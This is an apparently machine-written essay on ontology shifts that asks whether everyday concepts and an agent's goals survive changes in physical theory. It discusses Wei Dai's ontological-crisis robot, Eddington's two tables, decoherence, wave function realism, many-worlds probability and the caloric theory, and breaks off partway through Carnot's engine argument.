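# Ontology shifts and the stability of higher-level concepts, from physics to AI world models

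## What an ontology shift is, and the claim that it does no harm

An ontology is the set of entities, properties and states that a person, a theory or an AI system uses to describe the world. An ontology shift is a change from one ontology to another with different basic entities. Physics has gone through several. Physicists came to describe solid matter as a collection of atoms, and quantum mechanics later replaced those atoms with a wave function. Philosophers ask what becomes of tables, colours and persons after such a change. AI researchers ask a narrower question, which is what happens to a machine's goals when the machine replaces the description of the world that its designers used to specify them.

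Most people seem to be unharmed by ontology shifts. They learn some physics and go on using tables as before. One explanation is that everyday and specialist vocabularies contain no words for the lower-level entities, so a change among those entities doesn't affect the vocabularies. This explains the case of tables well, but it is much less clear whether it applies in general.

The owner of a kitchen table can say that it is a metre wide, that it wobbles, and that it belonged to her grandmother. She is using an upper-level vocabulary, a set of concepts for one domain that a speaker can apply without naming the underlying entities. Furniture, chemistry and morals are all such domains. A lower-level description covers the same things in terms of their parts or underlying physics, which for the table could be wood fibres, molecules or fields. The labels are relative, since chemistry is below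 furniture but above nuclear physics. An upper-level vocabulary has insulation if claims made in it need no revision when the lower-level description changes.

Insulation can hold for one claim and fail for a related one. If the owner learns about atoms and measures her table again, it is still a metre wide. But suppose she also believed that the wood was solid all the way through, with no gaps. That belief conflicts with atomic theory, although she never used the word "atom" in stating it. She can give it up, or she can keep calling the table solid and mean only that it resists a push. So a list of a vocabulary's words is not enough to tell whether it is insulated. We also need to know, before the shift, what its speakers were prepared to conclude from those words. If we wait until afterwards and label the claims that held up "upper-level" and those that failed "lower-level", we make the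 explanation true by definition.

### Words, inferences and values

"People keep their old concepts" can mean that they keep using the same words, drawing the same inferences, or wanting the same things. In the example, the table's owner still uses the word "table", no longer draws one inference (from "solid" to "no gaps"), and still prefers her grandmother's table to a replica.

Words are the weakest of these kinds of evidence, because a word can stay in use after people stop drawing nearly all the inferences that once went with it. In *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man*, Wilfrid Sellars (1962) describes an idealised early stage of human thought in which every object was a kind of person. At that stage, saying that the wind blew down a house implied that the wind had decided to do it or had acted thoughtlessly, and perhaps that someone could have persuaded it not to. People still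 say that the wind blew down a house, but they draw none of those conclusions. Sellars calls this a change in category, which he thinks is more radical than a change in belief. On his account, early humans understood being a tree as a way of being a person, so the concept of a tree had to change when people stopped thinking of trees as persons. If they had only believed that trees were also persons, they could have dropped that belief and kept the concept.

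Values raise a separate problem, which has drawn the most attention from people who think about machines. A reference page on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, defines an ontological crisis as what an agent, human or not, goes through when its model of reality changes. By that definition, every ontology shift is a crisis. It is more useful to define an ontological crisis narrowly, as the state of an agent whose goals are no longer well defined because they are stated in an ontology it has replaced. Which shifts cause a crisis in this narrower sense is an open question.

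### Wei Dai's hypothesis

The best-known account of why humans rarely notice such a crisis is Wei Dai's *Ontological Crisis in Humans* (2012), a post on the same forum. Dai starts with a robot whose job is to find spare change around its owner's house. Its model of the world contains coins, sofas, people and pets as basic objects. Its goals are given by a utility function, which assigns each possible state of the world a number for how much the robot wants it. The robot crashes when a prankster upgrades its model to modern particle physics.

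Let M be the set of states that the old model can represent, and let u be the utility function, which assigns a number to each state in M. The new model's states belong to a different set, P, of arrangements of particles, so u is not defined on them. A repair would need a translation t that maps each arrangement p in P to a state in M, so that u(t(p)) is a number.

Dai suggests that humans are in the robot's position. People's everyday models treat the self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic, and what people want is defined over those models. The models represent someone's pain as if it were a label attached to that person, and selfishness requires only treating the object labelled as oneself differently from the rest. To face the new physics fully, people would have to rebuild their model on it and translate their values to match, and Dai thinks we have little idea how to do either.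 As far as Dai can tell, people instead keep their old ontology and values and add some heuristics, which in a few circumstances use a formula from the new physics to improve a prediction. For instance, a cook might look up how long a microwave oven needs to heat a litre of soup, then go back to thinking about the soup in everyday terms.

Dai calls this arrangement "rather clever" because it lets people use modern physics without deciding which patterns of particles constitute pain, pleasure, or oneself. But it only avoids the problem, and Dai does not think it will work forever. It hardly seems able to handle a future in which people run as many copies or merge into group minds without clear boundaries. Dai also does not assume that a proper translation exists. Human world models are a hodgepodge produced by evolution, and there may be no principled way to translate values from them into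 physics.

The readers who replied disagreed about whether there was a problem. One said that learning that apples are made of atoms had not made them hard for him to eat, and another that he did not find applying morality a daily struggle. In response, they were asked when a fetus, or an animal, can feel pain that counts morally. This seems to me the right question to press, because it can be unclear whether the concept of pain applies, which is not a problem we have with apples.

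Another reader denied that the robot's problem applies to people. A person's senses and brain turn the world into a map, and the person's values turn that map into a verdict. Together, the two processes form a rule that goes from the world to a verdict, so values stated in terms of tables and people were about the real world all along. This works whenever the senses and brain produce a clear map. It doesn't help with a copied person, because the old map has one label for "self" and two candidates for it. A further comment generalizes the difficulty. If a translation only has to keep the robot collecting change in its original surroundings, a great many translations qualify, and they differ on everything else.

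Dai's hypothesis and the insulation explanation both predict that a physics student will go on laying the table, but for different reasons. On the insulation explanation, she has changed her mind about what tables are made of, but none of her other beliefs about tables depended on that. On Dai's hypothesis, the part of her thinking that governs what she wants still uses the old ontology, and her old beliefs have not been compared with the new physics. Dai does not propose an experiment that would distinguish the two explanations.

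A related view is that people have no single ontology to preserve, because they hold several languages for describing the world at once and switch between them as needed. One participant in an online debate about machine goals used this to argue that humans are poor evidence that goals survive an ontology shift, since a human is not an agent with one coherent ontology and one quantity to maximise. He added that the languages sometimes conflict, and that people sometimes go mad. *Students Flexible Use of Ontologies and the Value of Tentative Reasoning* (Hoehn and Finkelstein, 2018) provides some classroom evidence of the switching. It analysed three episodes from focus groups with students of modern physics and found that students could change how they categorised entities within a single stretch of reasoning. The sample is small and concerns quantum entities, so it does not show how the same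 students think about furniture or about what they want.

### Physics students and lost faith

The disagreement came up again in May 2026, in the comments on an essay about whether a highly intelligent machine could keep a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips. The essay argued that it takes effort to hold on to the concept of a paperclip through large ontology shifts. One commenter was surprised that anyone found this hard, since humans do it easily. He wrote that physics undergraduates do not usually change their tastes in art or stop having sex after an introductory course in quantum mechanics. Another commenter replied that it depends on the shift. In this commenter's view, ceasing to believe in an all-powerful and good creator can change a person's goals a great deal, and shifts about personal identity seem more likely to do so than learning that solid objects are really interacting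 forces.

The first commenter and the essay's writer then argued about causes. The writer asked whether a college course was supposed to make undergraduates orders of magnitude more intelligent, since the essay had attributed the shifts to greater intelligence. The first commenter read the essay as proposing a chain, in which intelligence changes the ontology and the new ontology changes the goals. He took the students as a counterexample to the last link, and suggested that greater intelligence might change ontologies and goals separately. Students who keep their goals refute the claim that every ontology shift disturbs values, but not the second commenter's version of the chain, in which some shifts change goals. Nobody produced data, and the point about students rests on common observation.

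A reply to the second commenter usefully stressed how large the quantum shift is. Physics no longer specifies a single history, and adding another way for an event to happen can make the event less likely. If the students' goals survive that, the size of a shift is a poor guide to the damage it does. Loss of faith also suggests this. LessWrong's reference page gives it as a clear example of an ontological crisis, but Dai doubts that it is a severe one, because a world of gods, self, other people and dumb matter is much closer to the same world without gods than either is to a world of particles. That is a fair measure of the distance between ontologies, but it looks wrong as a forecast of who will be upset. That seems to depend on whether the person's goals referred to the entity that has gone. A believer's goals may refer to God, whereas nobody's taste in art refers to the positions of atoms.

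A comment under Dai's post distinguishes finding out that something is not fundamental from finding out that it is not real, and the commenter thought the second was far harder to deal with. Atomic theory showed that tables are not fundamental, whereas the former believer concludes that God does not exist. Insulation is a plausible explanation in the first case but explains little in the second.

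### Two older accounts: Sellars and Carnap

Half a century before Dai's post, Sellars described everyday and physical descriptions as two competing "images" of man in the world. The manifest image is the framework in which humans came to be aware of themselves, and its basic objects include persons, animals, rivers and stones. It has room for careful observation and statistics, and excludes only the postulating of imperceptible entities to explain what perceptible things do. The scientific image is built by postulating such entities. Its evidence comes from the manifest image, yet it is meant to be complete, which makes the two rivals. Sellars thought that an everyday description could conflict with the scientific image even if it does not mention particles. A ladder poses no problem, because being a ladder consists in having parts of certain shapes in certain relations, but a pink ice cube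 is harder. It looks pink in every region, however small, and pinkness does not seem to consist of colourless particles standing in some relation. Someone who says that the cube simply is a system of particles therefore has to explain its colour.

Rudolf Carnap argues in *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) that much of this contest confuses two sorts of question. To speak about a new kind of entity, people adopt a linguistic framework, a system of new ways of speaking with its own rules. Questions inside the framework have ordinary answers. Observation can settle, for example, whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk. The question whether the whole world of things is real has no such answer, and Carnap replaces it with the practical question of whether to go on using the "thing language". The language's efficiency, fruitfulness and simplicity, which are matters of degree,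 bear on that decision. Facts can make a choice advisable without forcing it. Physicists, for example, use real numbers for positions in space, although every measurement yields a rational number, because using only rational numbers would greatly complicate geometry. On this view a person can take up the language of particles and keep the language of tables, provided that each is useful enough. Carnap notes that W. V. Quine saw no sharp line between accepting a language and accepting an assertion. If Quine is right, most real cases will mix choice and discovery. The size of a framework is also disputed. *Carnapian frameworks* (Broughton, 2021) discusses Matti Eklund's proposal that a framework is just a natural language such as English, in which case talk of tables and talk of electrons would usually belong to the same framework.

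### Three questions for any case

Sellars and Carnap leave different things to check, and the trouble with judging insulation after the event adds another. Three questions cover them.

1. **What did the upper-level vocabulary assume about the level below?** The table's owner assumed nothing about atoms when she gave its width, and something about gaps when she called it solid right through.
2. **What survived, and what did people revise?** The answer has to cover words, inferences and values separately. The owner kept the word "solid", dropped an inference from it, and wanted the same table as before.
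3. **Did facts or a choice settle the new usage?** Physics showed that the wood has gaps. It did not oblige anyone to keep the word "solid" for things that resist a push, and speakers could have decided that nothing is solid after all.

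## Tables, atoms and the wave function

In 1927 the astronomer Arthur Eddington gave lectures in Edinburgh that he said he had written at two tables. He was describing one piece of furniture in two ways, but he wrote as if each description had its own table. He published the lectures in 1928 as *The Nature of the Physical World*, and *Arthur Eddington's 1927 Gifford Lectures*, a page on the history of mathematics website MacTutor, reproduces his introduction. The familiar table has size and colour, lasts a long time, and above all is "substantial". The scientific table is "mostly emptiness", with electric charges rushing about in it. Together the charges fill less than a billionth of its bulk, by which Eddington meant a million-millionth.

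Eddington compared the two tables property by property. The scientific table holds up his writing paper because its charges keep striking the paper from below. It also holds up his elbow, with a negligible chance of the elbow going through. He found the two tables equally good for ordinary purposes, and the scientific table better only in unusual conditions. If the house caught fire, the scientific table would turn naturally into scientific smoke, whereas he could only regard the change in the familiar table as miraculous. He concluded that only the scientific table is really there, but that physics would never get rid of the familiar one.

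The British philosopher Susan Stebbing objected to this way of using words in *Philosophy and the Physicists* (1937). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Susan Stebbing* (2017) quotes a passage she had in mind, in which Eddington compares stepping on a plank to stepping on a swarm of flies, because the plank has "no solidity of substance". Stebbing replied that "solid" just means having properties like those of a plank, so a plank without solidity is a contradiction, and physicists need other words for what they have discovered. She also described entering a room, stumbling against a heavy table and bruising her leg on its hard edge, and atomic physics is no reason for her to correct any of that description.

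Stebbing had a more general reason for thinking so. In her earlier work on logic, she adopted G. E. Moore's distinction between understanding a statement and knowing its analysis. A person can know that there is a table in the room without a correct account of the facts that make this true. If so, physicists can replace that account without taking away what the person knew. This is the insulation explanation, applied to statements instead of vocabularies.

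It works for the bruised leg, but Eddington had another inference in mind. On the everyday conception as he described it, the paper stays up because there is substance beneath it, and substance by its nature keeps other substance out of its space. Atomic physics does contradict that. Stebbing was right that people can call a plank solid without believing it, but her argument about the meaning of the word doesn't show whether speakers did believe it. Eddington went on to argue that the new physics left room for spiritual and religious truths, and Stebbing also worried that readers who had accepted that planks aren't solid would be easier to persuade of this.

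### From charges to a wave function

Eddington's charges had positions in the room, but quantum mechanics in its usual form does not give them positions until someone measures them. It describes a single particle by a wave function, which assigns to every position a complex number with a size, the amplitude, and an angle, the phase. The square of the amplitude gives the probability of finding the particle at that position (Born's rule). When the wave function is large in two separate places, the particle is in a superposition of being in each. This differs from being in one unknown place, because the two parts of a superposition can interfere. If a particle can pass through either of two slits, the waves from the slits reinforce each other at some points on a screen and cancel at others, so a pattern of bands appears after many particles have reached the screen.

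The wave function of several particles needs a number for every combination of their positions. Giving each particle its own wave function in ordinary space would lose information about how their positions are related. Suppose two particles in a box repel each other so strongly that they are always in opposite halves, and each is equally likely to be in either half. Two separate wave functions would record only these individual chances, so they would give a one in four chance that both particles are on the left, when the true chance is zero. If the box has ten possible positions, the joint wave function needs a hundred numbers for two particles and a thousand for three.

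In continuous space each particle has three coordinates, so a wave function for N particles is defined over a space of 3N dimensions. Physicists call this space configuration space, and each point in it specifies where every particle is. Particles are entangled when their joint wave function does not split into a separate one for each particle, as with the pair in the box.

A table is easy to find in configuration space if one already knows about tables. In one region, every point is an arrangement of particles that makes up the table by the window, and in another, the same table by the door. When the table is by the window, the wave function has nearly all its amplitude in the first region. But the equations also allow wave functions that are large in both regions. Nobody has seen a table in such a state, and physicists have to explain why not.

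### How air molecules keep things in one place

The main part of the explanation is decoherence, the process by which contact with the environment stops the components of a superposition from interfering. Schlosshauer (2019), in *Quantum Decoherence*, introduces it with the two slits. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the wave functions of a particle that passes through slit 1 and slit 2, and let α and β be their weights in the superposition. As the particle passes, it disturbs its surroundings, leaving them in state E₁ if it goes through slit 1 and in state E₂ if it goes through slit 2. A particle in a superposition therefore becomes entangled with the surroundings. The probability of finding it at a point x on the screen is then

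P(x) = |α|²|ψ₁(x)|² + |β|²|ψ₂(x)|² + 2 Re{αβ\* ψ₁(x)ψ₂\*(x)⟨E₂|E₁⟩}

The first two terms give the pattern expected if each particle went through one slit or the other. The last term produces the bands. Its final factor, ⟨E₂|E₁⟩, measures how much the two states of the surroundings overlap. If the particle left no trace on the surroundings, the overlap is 1 and the bands are at full strength. If a measurement of the surroundings could perfectly reveal which slit the particle went through, the overlap is 0 and the bands disappear, even if nobody makes the measurement.

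Air causes decoherence in everything in a room. A molecule that bounces off a dust grain flies away differently depending on where the grain was, so it carries a record of the grain's position. The standard numerical example is a grain about ten micrometres across, in a superposition of two places ten micrometres apart. Erich Joos and H. Dieter Zeh worked out the first estimates of this kind in 1985, and a table in Schlosshauer's review gives a decoherence time of 10⁻³¹ seconds for the grain in ordinary air.

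That figure is far too short. It comes from a formula in which the rate of decoherence grows with the square of the separation, and the formula holds only while the separation is much smaller than the wavelength of the air molecules. At room temperature that wavelength is about 0.02 nanometres, roughly half a million times shorter than the separation. A single collision is then enough to tell the two places apart, and moving them further apart makes no difference. Schlosshauer explains this limit in the text, though the table ignores it. Schut, Andriolo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoherence rate expression due to air molecule scattering in spatial qubits*, give the rate for large separations as

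Γ = 2nR²√(2πkT/m)

Here n is the number of air molecules per cubic metre, R is the grain's radius, T is the temperature, m is the mass of a molecule and k is Boltzmann's constant. The formula gives the number of molecules that hit the grain each second. Room air has about 2.4 × 10²⁵ molecules per cubic metre, moving at about 470 metres per second on average, and the grain's cross-section is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ square metres. Multiplying these three numbers gives about 9 × 10¹⁷ collisions a second, so the superposition lasts about 10⁻¹⁸ seconds, roughly the time light takes to cross an atom.

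The corrected time is about ten trillion times longer than the one in the table, but the conclusion about dust is the same, and a piece of furniture has a much larger surface for molecules to hit. Even without air, decoherence would still be quick. Schlosshauer's table gives about one second for the same grain when only the cosmic background radiation, left over from the early universe, falls on it. That radiation has a wavelength of about a millimetre, so the formula does apply here. Experimenters have also measured how quickly collisions with gas molecules cause decoherence in fullerenes, which are large carbon molecules, and the rates agreed well with the theory.

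Decoherence also helps explain why tables have definite positions rather than some other definite property. In the standard models, the surroundings respond to where an object is, so superpositions of different positions decay much faster than superpositions of different speeds. The states that the surroundings disturb least last longest, and these are close to the ones people describe when they say where things are.

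### What decoherence leaves open

After decoherence, the wave function still contains both the table by the window and the table by the door, but measuring the table alone no longer reveals interference between them. The interference now involves the table and its surroundings, so detecting it would require measuring them all jointly. The question of why people find one table instead of two is known as the measurement problem.

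Schlosshauer gives two reasons that decoherence can't explain why measurements have outcomes. First, decoherence follows from the Schrödinger equation, the ordinary quantum equation of motion, which never removes a component of the wave function. Second, the calculations average over the surroundings, and physicists justify that step by assuming that measurements have outcomes and that Born's rule gives their probabilities. Using the result to explain why there are outcomes would therefore be circular.

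Physicists and philosophers have proposed several ways to reconcile a wave function that seems to put a table in two places with the single table we see. In collapse theories, the wave function sometimes contracts around one of its components. The de Broglie-Bohm theory adds particles that always have definite positions. Many-worlds interpretations keep every component and treat each as a world. On some other views, the wave function describes an observer's information or beliefs, so it never implied that a physical table was in two places.

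Supporters of these proposals disagree about what a table ultimately is, but they agree about how wide it is. Their agreement is some evidence for insulation, since a century of argument about the lower-level description has not led anyone to revise the measurements of tables. The evidence is weaker than it seems, though, because physicists would have rejected any proposal that gave the wrong width. Choosing candidates this way partly guaranteed agreement about the width, but not about whether the table exists.

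### Tables as patterns

One way to hold that tables exist is to treat them as patterns in whatever physics finds underneath. The usual starting point is Dennett (1991), who argued in *Real Patterns* that beliefs are real because attributing them lets us predict what people do without tracking what happens inside them. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics who defends many-worlds, applied the idea to quantum mechanics in *Everett and Structure* (2002), using tigers as his example. Tigers do not appear in any theory of basic physics. In principle someone could predict how a tiger hunts from its molecules, but this would mean solving about 10³⁵ equations at once, and the answer would not explain why the tiger ate the deer. Describing the hunt in terms of cells is much more useful, and describing it in terms of tigers, deer and grass is more useful still, though each step up adds a small risk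 of error.

Wallace draws from this a rule he calls Dennett's criterion. Under this rule, a large-scale object is a pattern that is real to the extent that theories which include it explain and predict well. The higher-level theory "floats free" of the lower one because it requires something that behaves like a tiger, whatever the tiger is made of. This explains the insulation, because if zoologists' explanations never used molecular details, new details will not undermine them.

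*Decoherence and Ontology* (Wallace, 2011) adds an argument from physics. Physicists describe vibrations in a crystal as particles called phonons. A phonon is only a pattern in the motion of the atoms, but physicists can create phonons, scatter them off neutrons and sometimes time their flight. There is no exact minimum time that a vibration must last to count as a phonon. Wallace thinks this is no reason to deny that phonons exist, just as mountains exist without exact edges. He says the same of the branches of the wave function that decoherence produces, which are separate for practical purposes but never perfectly so.

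Wallace also admits that, although someone with unlimited computing power and all the facts about molecules could derive every fact about tigers, no mechanical procedure would lead them to look for tigers. People find the pattern by trying out a description and seeing that it works. This makes the translation that Dai's robot needed look harder, because even complete physics would not identify sofas and coins as the patterns to look for.

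*The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory* (2023) objects that the criterion makes existence depend on how much error we are willing to accept. It illustrates the point with grids of small black and white squares, most of which roughly form a larger checkerboard. Someone predicting the squares would do well to start from the checkerboard. But a fundamental theory allows no error, so it would describe the individual squares and leave the checkerboard out. Wallace can agree with all of this, since he doesn't claim that tigers are part of the fundamental theory. The example doesn't settle whether something has to be fundamental to be real, which is what the dispute is about.

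More awkwardly, the criterion can imply that there are too many tables. In the Ghirardi–Rimini–Weber (GRW) collapse theory, a collapse makes the wave function large around one arrangement but never quite zero elsewhere. If it collapses onto the table by the window, a faint remainder still has the structure of the table by the door. By Dennett's criterion, that pattern seems to be real too. *Four Tails Problems for Dynamical Collapse Theories* (2015) discusses the philosopher Peter Lewis's reply that supporters of GRW should reject the criterion and tie large objects to the high-amplitude part of the wave function. The paper argues that rejecting it doesn't remove the problem. Supporters of GRW must still hold that the structure at the centre of a collapse produces a table, so they must explain why similar structure in the remainder does not.

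### A table without three dimensions

Some philosophers take the wave function to be the basic physical thing, a view called wave function realism. David Albert treats the wave function as a field, like a magnetic field, which has a value at each point in space. *Realism and instrumentalism about the wave function* (2014) quotes his account, in which the field has two values, an amplitude and a phase, at every point of configuration space. If this view is right, the basic space of the world has 3N dimensions, where N is the number of particles that physicists would ordinarily count in the universe, and the three dimensions of everyday space are not basic.

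Critics such as Tim Maudlin and Valia Allori object that this leaves no tables at all. *From the measurement problem to the primitive ontology programme* (2019) argues that configuration space gets its name from arrangements of particles in ordinary space, but if only the wave function exists, there are no such particles to arrange. The critics prefer a "primitive ontology", in which a physical theory starts with matter in three-dimensional space and uses the wave function to determine how it moves. Part of their reason is that physicists learned about wave functions from marks on screens and the positions of pointers, so a theory without such things would undermine the reasons for believing it.

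Suppose a point in a six-dimensional space has the coordinates (2, 7, 4, 1, 3, 9). It could represent one particle at (2, 7, 4) and another at (1, 3, 9), or one at (2, 3, 4) and another at (1, 7, 9), and nothing about the point favours either interpretation. *The Meaning of the Wave Function* (2016) raises this objection to attempts to derive a three-dimensional world from the wave function at a single moment.

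Albert answers by looking at how the wave function changes over time. In the equation of motion, the forces between particles depend on the distances between them, and those distances are correct only if the coordinates are grouped into the right threes. Under that grouping, parts of the wave function evolve as a table would, staying in one piece and stopping when they meet a wall. Other groupings are unlikely to produce anything that behaves like a lasting object. For Albert, whatever plays the role of a table is a table. Alyssa Ney also takes the high-dimensional wave function as basic, but according to *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function* (2015) she rejects the view that large objects are patterns of atoms. *The Point of Primitive Ontology* (2022) describes her alternative, in which the wave function gives rise to particle arrangements that are each only partly realised,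 in a three-dimensional space that is real but not fundamental.

Bradley Monton has raised the objection to wave function realism that matters most for insulation. People believe that tables are three-dimensional, and if wave function realism makes this false, it also makes many other ordinary judgements false, even though none of them is about particles. *Quantum Mechanics on Spacetime I* (2009) replies that the wave function realist denies only that three-dimensional objects are fundamental, and still accepts that they exist and that there are truths about them.

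The reply works if Albert or Ney can recover the objects, because someone who measures a table's height, width and depth is not making a claim about fundamental space. If neither can, talk about furniture has always depended on a fact about the level below that nobody had thought to state. The argument from the equation of motion makes it more likely that one of them can, though it uses a grouping that physicists knew from the three-dimensional world.

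### Denying that there are tables

Peter van Inwagen's argument that there are no tables doesn't rely on quantum mechanics. He holds that several things make up a further thing only when together they form a living organism. So the table's owner exists, but where she sees a table there are only particles arranged tablewise. He doesn't want her to talk differently. He thinks ordinary remarks about tables can be true, much as people can truthfully say that the sun moved behind the trees even though they know that the Earth turns.

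Amie Thomasson replies that the rules for using the word "table" already settle the question. Competent speakers apply it where something is arranged and used in a certain way, so particles arranged tablewise are enough for there to be a table. In her view, someone who accepts the arrangement but denies that there is a table has misunderstood the word. Van Inwagen's supporters can answer that rules about words do not decide how many objects the world contains. Thomasson can agree, because on her account what exists depends on the particles, and the rules only determine what we call the result. Her position is close to Carnap's view of questions asked inside a linguistic framework.

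The quantum shift affects van Inwagen's paraphrase more than the ordinary sentence, because only the paraphrase refers to the lower level. He replaces "there is a table by the window" with a sentence about particles and where they are. If the world is fundamentally a wave function on configuration space, there may be no such particles, and he needs a new paraphrase, while the table's owner can keep the original sentence.

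### Chance and "what will happen"

Talk about the future is a harder case. Suppose the owner agrees to sell her table if a counter detects the decay of a certain atom in the next minute, and the chance of this is 90 per cent. When she asks whether she will sell it, she assumes that she will either sell it or keep it, but not both. Collapse theories and the de Broglie-Bohm theory are compatible with this assumption.

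It is false in the many-worlds interpretation, which began with Hugh Everett in the 1950s. At the end of the minute, the wave function has one component in which the counter has clicked and she sells the table, and another in which it hasn't and she keeps it. Decoherence stops the two from interfering, and each component contains someone who remembers making the agreement. She never mentioned wave functions, but her question now seems to have two correct answers.

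When a world branches, it is hard to say which later person is the original observer. Wallace (2002) quotes Jeffrey Barrett's complaint that unless the many-worlds theory includes a rule for which later world continues an earlier one, it has no account of an observer who lasts long enough to test it. Wallace answers that persons, like tigers, are patterns, and that physics doesn't need an exact rule for when a pattern continues. This answer handles an observer's past fairly well, since each later person can trace her memories back to one earlier person, but it helps less with her future, where the pattern continues twice. The copied person in the debate over Dai's post raises the same problem.

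Many-worlds theorists also need a reason to use the squared amplitude, 0.9, as the probability. A 90 per cent chance usually means that one outcome is much more likely to happen than the other. If both will happen, the owner might as well count them and give each a probability of a half.

Wallace, in work after 2002, and Hilary Greaves largely agree on how to answer this second difficulty. Both draw on a line of argument that David Deutsch began, which tries to show that anyone who follows certain principles of rational choice will weight the branches by squared amplitude when deciding what to do. They add that counting branches fails because decoherence does not divide the wave function into a definite number of them. They disagree about what the owner should think while she waits. Wallace wants to keep ordinary talk of uncertainty. He argues that words get their meanings from how people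 use them, and that if the many-worlds interpretation is true, people have always said "I don't know what will happen" just before the world branched. The best interpretation of their words is then one on which they were usually right. Greaves gives up such talk because, in her view, the owner knows that both outcomes will occur and has nothing to be uncertain about. She holds that it is still rational for the owner to care nine times as much about the branch in which the table is sold.

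Critics answer that the principles of choice assume too much. An owner might reasonably care, for instance, about how fortunes are spread among her successors, as a parent might care about equality among children. The weights alone would then not settle what she should do. Critics also object that advice about betting doesn't explain why anyone should believe quantum mechanics. Physicists accepted the theory because experiments gave the frequencies it predicted, but if every sequence of results occurs in some branch, some observers see the wrong frequencies. Defenders reply that these observers are in branches with very little total weight, but this helps only if weight already bears on what an observer should expect.

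A further difficulty, which Schlosshauer raises, is that the decoherence calculations that separate the branches rely on Born's rule, so deriving the rule from the branches risks arguing in a circle. Wallace can try to avoid this by treating small amplitudes as small changes to the structure of the wave function, without calling them improbable. Whether that is enough is still disputed.

The disagreement between Wallace and Greaves looks like a choice of language in Carnap's sense. They accept the same wave function and would largely advise the same bets, but differ over whether "uncertain" is still a good word for someone about to branch. Whether the other outcome also happens is a question of fact. Some collapse theories predict that large superpositions will break down even when isolated from their environment, and physicists are testing this by preparing larger and larger ones. If a collapse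 theory passed those tests, the owner could still ask whether she will sell the table and expect one answer.

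## Heat after the caloric theory

Quantum mechanics did not affect the width of a table, but an earlier change in physics did affect a quantity that people used in everyday calculations. Around 1800, many chemists thought that every body contained a definite amount of heat, and they could reason about that amount without mentioning particles. The physicists who replaced the caloric theory in the mid-1800s found that no such amount exists.

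### One concept or two

Between 1657 and 1667, the Accademia del Cimento in Florence carried out some of the first systematic experiments with thermometers. Museo Galileo's *Thermometric scales of the Accademia del Cimento* describes the academy's favourite weather thermometer, which had 50 degrees. It read 13.5 in melting ice, and alcohol left in the summer sun nearly always reached about 40. In an experiment described in Museo Galileo's *An experiment by the Accademia del Cimento*, the academicians treated cold as something that ice gives out. They put a thermometer at the focus of a mirror to find out whether the mirror would reflect the cold of ice as it reflects the heat of embers.

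The psychologists Marianne Wiser and Susan Carey argued in 1983 that the academicians had a single concept where later physicists have two, temperature and heat. The academicians thought of a source of heat or cold as acting more or less strongly on a thermometer, and did not ask separately how hot the source was and how much heat it gave up. A cup of water and a bathful of water at 50 °C are equally hot, but the bath will melt far more ice. Having very good thermometers did not lead the academicians to draw this distinction.

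Joseph Black, a Scottish chemist and physician, did draw it. In the lectures excerpted in *Joseph Black (1728-1799)*, he warns against confusing the quantity of heat in bodies with its "general strength or intensity", which is what a thermometer shows. People had supposed that the heat needed to warm a body by one degree was proportional to the quantity of matter in it, and Black says that he saw the mistake in 1760. His evidence was an older experiment with mercury and water. If equal volumes of water at 100 degrees Fahrenheit and mercury at 150 are shaken together, the mixture should settle at 125 if each needs the same heat per degree. Black gives the result as 120. The mercury has cooled by 30 degrees and warmed the water by only 20, although it is more than thirteen times as heavy. (Modern values give about 116, which makes the mercury's capacity for heat smaller still.)

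Black also found that a body can take in heat, which he called latent heat, without getting hotter. Ice at 0 °C stays at 0 °C until it has melted, and melting a kilogram of it takes about as much heat as warming the resulting water to 80 °C.

### Heat as a fluid

The caloric theory explained these results by treating heat as a substance. Psillos's *Resisting the pessimistic induction* (1999) describes caloric as an indestructible fluid of fine particles that raised the temperature of any body that absorbed it. Antoine Lavoisier made caloric part of his new chemistry and held that it took two forms. Free caloric affected a thermometer, while combined caloric was bound into the substance of a body, which accounted for latent heat. Since the fluid could not be created or destroyed, the total quantity of heat had to stay the same in every process. Throughout this period there was also a rival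 theory that heat was a motion of the parts of a body.

For many purposes the choice between them made no difference. Suppose someone mixes 1 kg of water at 20 °C with 1 kg at 80 °C in a vessel that lets no heat escape. Let c be the heat needed to warm a kilogram of water by one degree, and T the final temperature. The heat that the cold water gains equals the heat that the hot water loses:

c(T − 20) = c(80 − T), so T = 50 °C

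A caloric theorist explains this as fluid moving from one kilogram to the other. In the later theory, about 126 kilojoules of energy moves instead, but the equation is the same.

Stirring can warm water even when no hotter body is present to supply caloric. In the experiments that James Joule reported in *On the Mechanical Equivalent of Heat* (1850), a falling weight turned a paddle in an insulated vessel of water, and the water warmed. Joule found that 772 pounds falling one foot would warm a pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit, which is within about one per cent of the modern figure of 4.2 kilojoules per kilogram per degree Celsius. The effect is small and hard to measure, since a 10 kg weight has to fall about 43 metres to warm a kilogram of water by one degree Celsius.

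Caloric theorists could explain heating by friction by saying that rubbing forces combined caloric out of a body, as squeezing forces water out of a sponge. But then the supply should run out, and a rubbed body should differ afterwards from one warmed over a fire. Joule could keep heating water by stirring it, and the result was ordinary warm water. He also found nearly the same ratio of work to heat when he used mercury, and when he rubbed pieces of cast iron together, which would be a strange coincidence if each material were releasing its own store of caloric. Young (2015), in *Heat, work and subtle fluids*, gives Joule the major role in establishing the conservation of energy, the principle that replaced the conservation of heat.

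### A correct limit from a false premise

The caloric theory had its most impressive success in 1824, when the French military engineer Sadi Carnot used it to study how much work an engine could get out of heat. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Heat*, he compared a steam engine to a waterwheel, with caloric falling from the hot boiler to the cold condenser and the engine drawing work from the fall.

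Carnot's best possible engine never lets caloric pass directly between bodies at different temperatures, since that would waste part of the fall in temperature. A gas expands while in contact with the boiler, taking in heat at the boiler's temperature. It then keeps expanding with no heat entering or leaving, which cools it to the condenser's temperature. The engine next compresses the gas in contact with the condenser, where it gives off heat, and then compresses it in isolation until it returns to its initial state. Every step can run in reverse, so the same engine can use work to move heat from the condenser to the boiler.

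Suppose this reversible engine does 200 joules of work when a certain quantity of caloric falls, and another engine does 250 joules with an equal fall. The second engine can drive the reversible one backwards, which uses 200 joules and returns all the caloric to the boiler. The only net change is 50 joules of work left over. Repeating this would yield unlimited work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. He concluded that no engine can do more work than a reversible one with the same fall of caloric between the same two temperatures, and that this limit is the same for steam, air or any other substance.

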